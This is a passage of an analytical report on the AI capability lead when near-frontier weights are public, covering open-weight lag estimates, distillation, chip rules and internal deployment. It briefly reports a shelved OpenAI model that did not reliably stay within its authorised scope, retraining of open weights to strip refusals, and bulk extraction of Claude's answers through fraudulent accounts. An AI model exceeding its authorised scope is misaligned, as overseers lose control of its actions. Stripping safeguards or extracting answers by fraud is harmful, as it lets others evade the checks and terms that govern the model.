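# Whether a few months' lead in AI matters when near-frontier model weights are public

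## What is a frontier lead, and why would public weights reduce its value?

A frontier lead in AI is the advantage that the developer of the most capable model has over everyone whose best available model is weaker. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In 2026 most frontier models belong to a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their models but keep them private. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, publish models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best private ones by about four months on average since January. People disagree about whether a lead of that length is worth much.

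### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and what that money buys ends up largely in the weights. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

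An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The more familiar term "open source" is usually inaccurate, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Others can therefore use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and the developer keeps much of the know-how needed to produce the next one.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the weights still has them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, call release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo their publication. After release,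 the company also cannot choose its users, watch for abuse or withdraw a faulty version, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a state or a large company gains far more from downloading a frontier model than a hobbyist does. The hobbyist's disadvantage seems to be temporary, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

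### From the laboratory to the public

A closed model is one that outsiders can access only through its developer's service or as selected partners. Developers can also keep a model entirely to themselves. The table lists the possibilities from most private to most public.

| State of the model | Who can use it | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists | Google's Flamingo |
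| Restricted release | Partners whom the developer selects | Each partner's access | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
| General release | Customers of the developer's service | Filters, monitoring, withdrawal | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing over copies already made | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 |

One model may pass through several of these states, with months between them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be deployed externally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that companies increasingly use highly capable models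 internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. Internal use also affects later public releases, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) stresses, because a company that uses its best system to speed up its own research is deciding in private what the public will get and when.

For measuring a lead, this means that the clock starts when the laboratory's own staff get the model. A laboratory's full lead over people who rely on downloads is roughly the sum of two intervals:

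full lead = internal gap + open-weight lag

The internal gap is the time between a capability's first internal use and its public release in a closed model. The open-weight lag is the time from that release to the first open-weight model of equal capability. Epoch AI's four-month estimate covers only the open-weight lag, and Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

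### Lead as time and lead as capability

A lead can mean how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now, or it can mean how much better the leader's model is today. On a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the first is a horizontal distance and the second a vertical one. If the frontier improves at a steady rate, the two have a simple relation:

gap in capability ≈ rate of progress × lag in time

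A constant lag in months can mean a small difference between the models or a very large one, depending on how fast the frontier advances. Suppose a follower always trails by four months. If the frontier gains one point a month on some scale, the follower is four points behind. If progress speeds up to three points a month, the follower is twelve points behind.

Progress has been uneven. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores about five points above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier. GPT-5 came out nearly four months after o3 and scores fewer than three points higher. So a developer seven weeks behind in April 2025 would have faced a bigger capability gap than a developer nearly four months behind that August. Each score is uncertain by several points (GPT-5's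 interval is 146 to 158), so this example shows how the same lead in time can mean different leads in capability, but it is weak evidence of how large the gaps actually were.

People who confuse the two meanings can easily talk past one another. In June 2026 a tracker by yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured how long each open-weight model trailed the first closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, nine points higher. Both gaps describe the same day, but quoting 3.4 months will probably leave a different impression of how close the race is than quoting nine points.

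Both figures also measure past lags, showing how quickly followers reached a level that the leader has since left behind. The holder of a lead wants to know when a rival will match today's best model, and past lags are only a rough guide to that. An average score does not show which abilities the leader has and the follower lacks. A gap of a few points might consist of slightly better marks on many tests, or it might include one new ability with large consequences, such as finding and combining software flaws without human help.

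### The margin or the use

On one view, the leader's margin over public models is decisive, because the newest model may do things that no number of copies of an earlier model could do. The leader can use this advantage in two ways. It can put the model to work on AI research, get its next model sooner and so widen the lead, which Stix and colleagues call a "winner takes all" dynamic. Or it can use the new ability directly, before rivals can counter it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, makes both arguments. It argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead, and that a government could deploy a new capability in vulnerability discovery or autonomous targeting in "weeks, not years". Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is much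 longer than the lead they appear to have, which suggests that even a strong believer in the value of a lead may not think a few months is enough.

The opposing view is that using AI well matters more than having a slightly better model. Most of what an economy or an army gets from AI comes from ordinary tasks, which near-frontier models already do well enough, and those models are available to everybody. The people, data and reorganised work needed to turn a model into results are scarcer, so a country or firm that is good at these will outdo a rival with a slightly better model and few users. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, an unnamed investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. The same article reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly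 use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. Rivals also lose little by waiting if they can soon copy whatever the leader has. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes even human-level AI as something that competitors "can and will replicate", and recalls that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in their importance. The investor's 95% is a guess about the future, and it counts queries, so the remaining 5% could be the ones used to discover a drug or break into a bank. OpenRouter's rankings measure volume on one marketplace, which is weak evidence of the value of the work. Anthropic grants that China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence if it built near-frontier systems into its economy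 and security services faster than democracies did. The disagreement depends on how much of the total value lies in tasks that only the best model can do, and on whether success in those tasks makes the lead grow.

### Whose lead

Whether a lead matters may depend on who is ahead of whom. When one American company leads another by a few months, it mostly gains customers, talent and investment. If weights are public, no company can charge much for capabilities that a customer could get by downloading a free model and renting chips to run it.

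The United States' lead over China is different from closed models' lead over open ones. Commentators often conflate the two because so many of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further and calls open versus closed the true race. But OpenAI and Nvidia have published weights too, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. A count of downloadable models would also miss any model kept secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 company statement that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry.

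The owners of closed models also have a lead over everyone who relies on downloadable models, including other governments, small companies, universities and criminals. Public weights reduce this lead more directly than any other, because each release gives all of these groups a better model to start from.

Another kind of lead is that of defenders over attackers, which has little to do with nationality. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, so they could repair flaws before others exploited them. This lead lasts until attackers get a comparable capability without safeguards, for example through an open-weight release.

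### What a state can still keep secret

A government that wants exclusive use of advanced AI can restrict access to closed models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Anthropic could obey because every user reached the models through a service it controlled. No comparable order would work on weights that people in dozens of countries have already saved to their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that risk spreads internationally and irreversibly once weights are released.

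If the best public model can do nine tenths of what a government's secret model can do, secrecy protects only the remaining tenth, and only until the next public model closes the gap. The government cannot make the other nine tenths scarce again, but it can still hide how it trained the model, what it uses the model for, and which flaws the model has found in a rival's systems. It can also restrict chips, which rivals need both to train models and to run the largest ones.

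Even the remaining margin is hard to guard, because rivals could steal the model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Rivals could also use distillation, training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires only ordinary access to the stronger model's answers. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. A state that takes secrecy seriously would thus have to keep its best models off the market, and its companies would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. The margin could grow again if the Chinese laboratories do stop releasing their best work, because the public level rises only while somebody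 keeps publishing.

The value of a lead then depends on how large it is, how long it lasts and what its holder can do in that time. What a holder can do varies widely by use. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so a few months' head start was plainly useful to them. But Amodei expects that a defence against a virus engineered with the help of AI would take years to build, even in the best case.

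## How far behind the best closed models are the best open-weight models?

By most published measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 are three to six months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag seems to be longer on tests whose questions developers have never seen. It may also grow in 2027, because the United States has restricted Chinese labs' access to rented chips and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers.

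Several groups have estimated the lag using different measures. Epoch AI uses the ECI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026), measures the lag in days on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses time horizons measured by METR, a testing organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, here 50%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, uses its own composite of benchmarks. The table also gives results for 17 individual benchmarks.

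| Estimate | Period or date | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | January 2023 to October 2025 | Statistical tie on the ECI | 3.5 months (rounded to 3 in the headline); 7 points |
| Epoch AI, second estimate | January to May 2026 | Statistical tie on the ECI | 4 months; 8 points |
| Epoch AI, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | Higher ECI score | 6 months |
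| 17 benchmarks, those with public questions | May 2026 | Reaching a set score | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, those with private questions | May 2026 | Reaching a set score | 8 to 10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | April to June 2026 | Higher score on four tests of agentic work | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6); 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Equal time horizon on a fitted trend | 4.4 months |
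| Raschka, at release | November and December 2026 | Equal score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 175 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Raschka, as of 3 December | December 2026 | Same | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

Epoch AI's two averages are weak evidence that the gap has widened. The first has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily contains the second, and Epoch AI changed its averaging method in between. In 2025 it averaged over levels of capability, measuring how long open-weight models took to match each level after closed models reached it. In 2026 it averaged over days, measuring how long before each day closed models had first reached the level of the best open-weight model available.

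### From one gap to an average

The basic calculation counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score on a test and an open-weight model matching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, came out on 12 September 2024 and set new highs on several tests. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and R1 matched several of those scores, a gap of 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka also puts the gap at 130 days.

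A single gap is weak evidence, because the test may happen to suit one of the two models. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation on many tests and at many scores, such as every fifth percentage point. They also have to judge whether the first model recorded as reaching a given score really was the first, since few tests cover every model. If nobody tested the earliest open-weight model capable of reaching that score, the measured gap is too long.

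The estimated lag between the same two developers can double depending on which tests are used. DeepSeek matched OpenAI in four months on some tests, but took longer on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models. On those benchmarks, R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's model, and an updated R1 closed the gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview was released.

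Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from different tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date.

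Mozilla's estimate works through growth rates. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months, then a follower who is L months behind can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months and that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons would then be 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long, so when closed models can manage a twelve-hour task, open-weight models could manage one of about seven hours. Mozilla also estimates that open-weight horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That forecast deserves little trust because Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction and METR has tested few open-weight models.

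### Lag at release and lag today

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. According to Raschka, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and Fable 5.1 was 93 days old, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

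A lag measured at release makes open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they usually are. Suppose a record-setting open-weight model arrives every four months and is always two months behind at release. The lag then grows from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. Kimi's 64 days is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's four months. Raschka's other figures, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, are also lags at release.

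These figures all describe past gaps, and nobody yet knows how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points against Kimi's 337.

Estimating the forward-looking figure from recent closed models would give too low a result, because only leads that have ended can be averaged. Of the leads that closed models opened in September 2026, those that had ended by early December had lasted about three months at most, and the longer ones were still running. Dating each gap by when an open-weight model caught up avoids this bias, but the result then describes leads that began some time ago.

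### Why eight points count as four months

Epoch AI's estimates of the gap in points and in months seem inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released fourteen months later, scores 159. At that pace of about 15 points a year, an eight-point gap corresponds to more than six months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides whether an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times, each time from a random resample of its benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open-weight model can meet this threshold even if the best estimate of its score is a few points lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight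 model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The frontier also moves in jumps, which shortens the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and the next closed model to raise the record, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 153.5 on 18 November. If the frontier had risen smoothly, it would have passed 151.6 in late September. Because no closed model reached that score until Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6's lag is measured from November, and on 28 May 2026 it was a little over six months by best estimates.

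The lenient rule shortens the lag further, to 3.7 months. Gemini 3 Pro scores less than two points above Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro less than three, while each score is uncertain by several points. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with both, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record again.

Four months is thus closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores than to a best guess. Six months is probably a fairer single estimate for early 2026 from the same data.

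### Why the estimates disagree

Training towards public tests is probably the largest source of disagreement. When a test's questions are public, developers can practise on them or on close imitations. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, so its own estimate of the lag may be too short. Across the 17 benchmarks in the table, the lag is nearly twice as long on private questions as on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues write that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

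The private tests are also biased, in a way that makes the lag look longer. To keep their questions from leaking, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies that promise to keep no data. These hosts sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which makes it perform slightly worse than it should. Comparing several hosts catches some errors, but not all. The true lag on unfamiliar questions may therefore be somewhat under eight to ten months, though there would have to be a lot of bad hosting for it to be as short as four.

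Changes to an index can also affect the measured gap. In the 1 September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 by about the end of November, a gap of 18 points. Better American models account for part of the change. But Artificial Analysis had also revised the index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed. Raschka avoided this problem by using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

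Even on a fixed scale, the gap changes with each release. Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, while Epoch AI's average for the first five months of the year was eight. The gap has sometimes disappeared. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. An estimate of the lag from a single day can therefore differ from the average by months.

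The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in cyber skills. In Mozilla's compilation, which draws mostly on companies' own tests, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on a test of computer-terminal tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding several facts scattered through a very long document, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores 41%, against 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

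It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the 17 benchmarks, both public and private, it was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and find that in each new period open-weight models took half as long to match the period's first closed model. Their result depends on which model they count as first. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, but GLM-5.2 took six to pass GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time and scored higher. Measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, so it did not halve. Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. They were 71 days in July 2024, 130 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 in November 2026.

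### How followers catch up

Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know what is possible. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes a research advance, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Other laboratories then work out what the advance was and reproduce it. With reasoning models, OpenAI had to discover that longer thinking improved results, while DeepSeek could see this from o1-preview. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, so a laboratory four months behind them is two or three releases behind.

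Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is a more direct method. Good answers to hard questions are expensive to get from human experts, and another company's model can supply them cheaply. Distillation helps mainly with post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. It helps less with pretraining, the long and costly first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

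Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of extracting Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which leading laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had replied by the time it published its account. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation within a years-long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

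Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it put the number of suspicious exchanges at nearly 200 million and named Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, according to a 26 November Reuters report published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has similarly accused people associated with Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

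Anthropic's counts are evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk. They do not measure how much the resulting models improved, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to attribute its rivals' success to copying. The rise from 16 million to 200 million may partly reflect better detection. Better evidence of how much distillation helps comes from Reuters, whose unnamed sources say that safeguards against it have slowed Moonshot AI and helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship. If so, distillation had been saving both companies time. The same sources say that Moonshot AI has turned to models from Google and Meta for training data. Defences at two companies may therefore achieve little while a third company's strong model remains easy to query.

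### Compute and "secret sauce"

If leaders owed their position to secret methods, followers could catch up by learning the secrets. If they owed it to compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training, followers would need chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They assembled 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Then they estimated this equation:

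ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps gains near the top of the scale from looking smaller than they are. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", captures whatever lets one company consistently score higher than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

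They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β turns it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.69, which means that a developer in late 2024 could reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than a developer in early 2023, just by using what everybody had learned. Differences in compute efficiency between developers were larger still, up to 61-fold. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

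Compute still mattered most at the frontier because it grew by far more than any of these factors. The table shows, in log-odds, what contributed to two changes: the best score in the data rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, and the smallest major-developer model able to score at least 15% became smaller.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
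|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Net change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which alone would have more than accounted for its gain. The smallest adequate model needed 50 times less compute than its predecessor. Shared progress and the developer's own methods made up for that reduction about equally. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute, and that secret methods matter more for making small, cheap models than for advancing the frontier.

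These findings have serious limits as a guide to 2026. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which have since come to dominate the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. They had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for the big closed models, and the developer effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. "Secret sauce" is also a loose label that covers good data, good engineering and distillation from another model, so a company that distilled Claude would appear to have clever methods of its own.

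The split nevertheless helps explain how a follower with fewer chips can stay close. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it on the ECI. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, shared progress would have taken about two years to make up an elevenfold shortfall in compute. So either efficiency now improves much faster than it did before 2025, or Moonshot AI also benefited from its own methods or from distillation. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so the shortfall could be much smaller or larger than elevenfold.

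### Could the lag grow to nine months?

Chinese laboratories rent many of their best chips abroad because American export controls stop them from importing those chips. On 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule began to restrict these rentals. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to rent a Chinese company more than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

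Unnamed people familiar with the companies told Reuters about the expected delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

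Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months from the three to six months it attributes to Mozilla. It gives no source or calculation for the nine months, and neither the Reuters report nor VOA's contains such an estimate. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison of GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 as evidence of a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence. The comparison appears to be Epoch AI's cyber result, which is a poor guide to general capability.

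The number is still plausible. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from 1 September 2026, so if no Chinese laboratory publishes anything better before June 2027, the lag on Raschka's index will reach nine months. Kimi K4 would then reduce the lag, but perhaps not by much. If K4 comes out at the start of July 2027 and only matches Claude Fable 5.2, which was already available on 3 December, it will be about seven months behind on release. Doubling the interval between a developer's releases from six months to twelve would also add three months to its average lag, even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

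But China's lag depends on whichever of its laboratories is ahead, and the rule affects them unequally. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. On 23 November, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter of the parameters planned for GLM-5.5. The company claims that a new design lets the model match those with two to three trillion parameters, although Kimi K3.1 Pro still led Raschka's comparison ten days later.

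Huawei's chips are a weak substitute for Nvidia's for now. Tom's Hardware puts the upcoming Ascend 950DT at 1 to 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei could make up part of the difference by using more chips, but Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

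Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences against distillation to take effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt post-training and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing power would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind the next generation. He thinks the gap will widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could later leave Chinese laboratories less exposed to American restrictions. Given this forecast and the release delays, a Chinese lag of six to nine months during 2027 is a reasonable expectation, though a single strong release could prove it wrong.

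The open-weight lag need not follow the Chinese lag. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days behind the closed frontier. The chip rule does not affect American developers. If they keep publishing models as close to the frontier as Ergo was at release, then even with the worst Chinese delays, anyone who relies on downloaded models would be roughly six months behind just after each release. The lag would then grow until the next one.

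## How far ahead of released models are the laboratories' internal models?

Nobody publishes a regular measure of this gap. A few cases with known dates suggest that in 2026 laboratories' best internal models were roughly two to four months ahead of their released ones, and further ahead when a laboratory held a model back for safety reasons. This estimate is much weaker than the estimate for open-weight models, because only the companies know when their staff first used a model, and they rarely disclose it.

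An outsider usually sees only part of the interval:

internal gap = (first public sign − first internal use) + (general release − first public sign)

Laboratories normally keep secret the date they first had a model internally, so most cases show only the minimum time between that date and the model's release.

### The dated cases

| Model | Existed by | Restricted access | General release | Interval |
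|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | February 2023, through a waiting list for Microsoft's Bing | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | March 2026, when METR evaluated it | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | At least 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, when OpenAI warned of its cyber risk | 3 September 2026 | Due within days of 3 September | At least 4 weeks |
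| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, when the press reported on it | None known | OpenAI dropped its plan for October | Still open when reported |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026, when OpenAI announced a result | None known | None by 6 October 2026 | Still open on that date |
| Claude models behind the lattice papers | 16 November 2026, when Anthropic shared drafts | None known | None by 30 November 2026 | At least 2 weeks, still open |

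GPT-4 is the one case in which the developer disclosed how early it had the model. According to OpenAI's documentation (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the following months testing and improving it before the release in March 2023. But no competitor was selling a comparable model that winter, so this seven-month gap is a poor guide to 2026.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the earliest date in the table for that model, and published the result in May. The general release date is that of Claude Fable 5, which Raschka's count puts at 177 days before 3 December, or 9 June. Fable 5 is a later model, so the ten weeks are how long the public waited to buy a model of the same class, assuming that Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview. The wait is longer if only a release of Mythos itself counts. On 29 July, seven weeks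 after Fable 5 came out, Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) described Mythos as "(still) unreleased".

OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk, according to Reuters (August 2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, so its staff were evidently already using the model. On 3 September it began giving Astra to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

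Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). For a model like this, the gap between internal availability and public release may never close.

The mathematics model is a different case because OpenAI published its work but did not release the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The same model was behind a September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and OpenAI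 warned that the others might contain errors. Other mathematicians can now build on the theorems without access to the model, and such work can follow quickly. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions that recent attacks on a family of encryption schemes build on another OpenAI result, a refutation of a well-known conjecture about how slow certain computations must be.

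In the two cases from 2026 that ended in a release, the internal model was ahead by at least ten weeks in one and four weeks in the other. Adding some weeks for internal use before the first public sign of each model gives the estimate of two to four months. This is a judgement from two cases and could easily be off by a factor of two. Including the cases where the model had not yet been released would raise the estimate. But models that attract attention before release tend to be the powerful and troublesome ones, and a routine update may reach customers within weeks of reaching staff.

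### What "unreleased" can mean

People use the word for at least three situations, which end in different ways.

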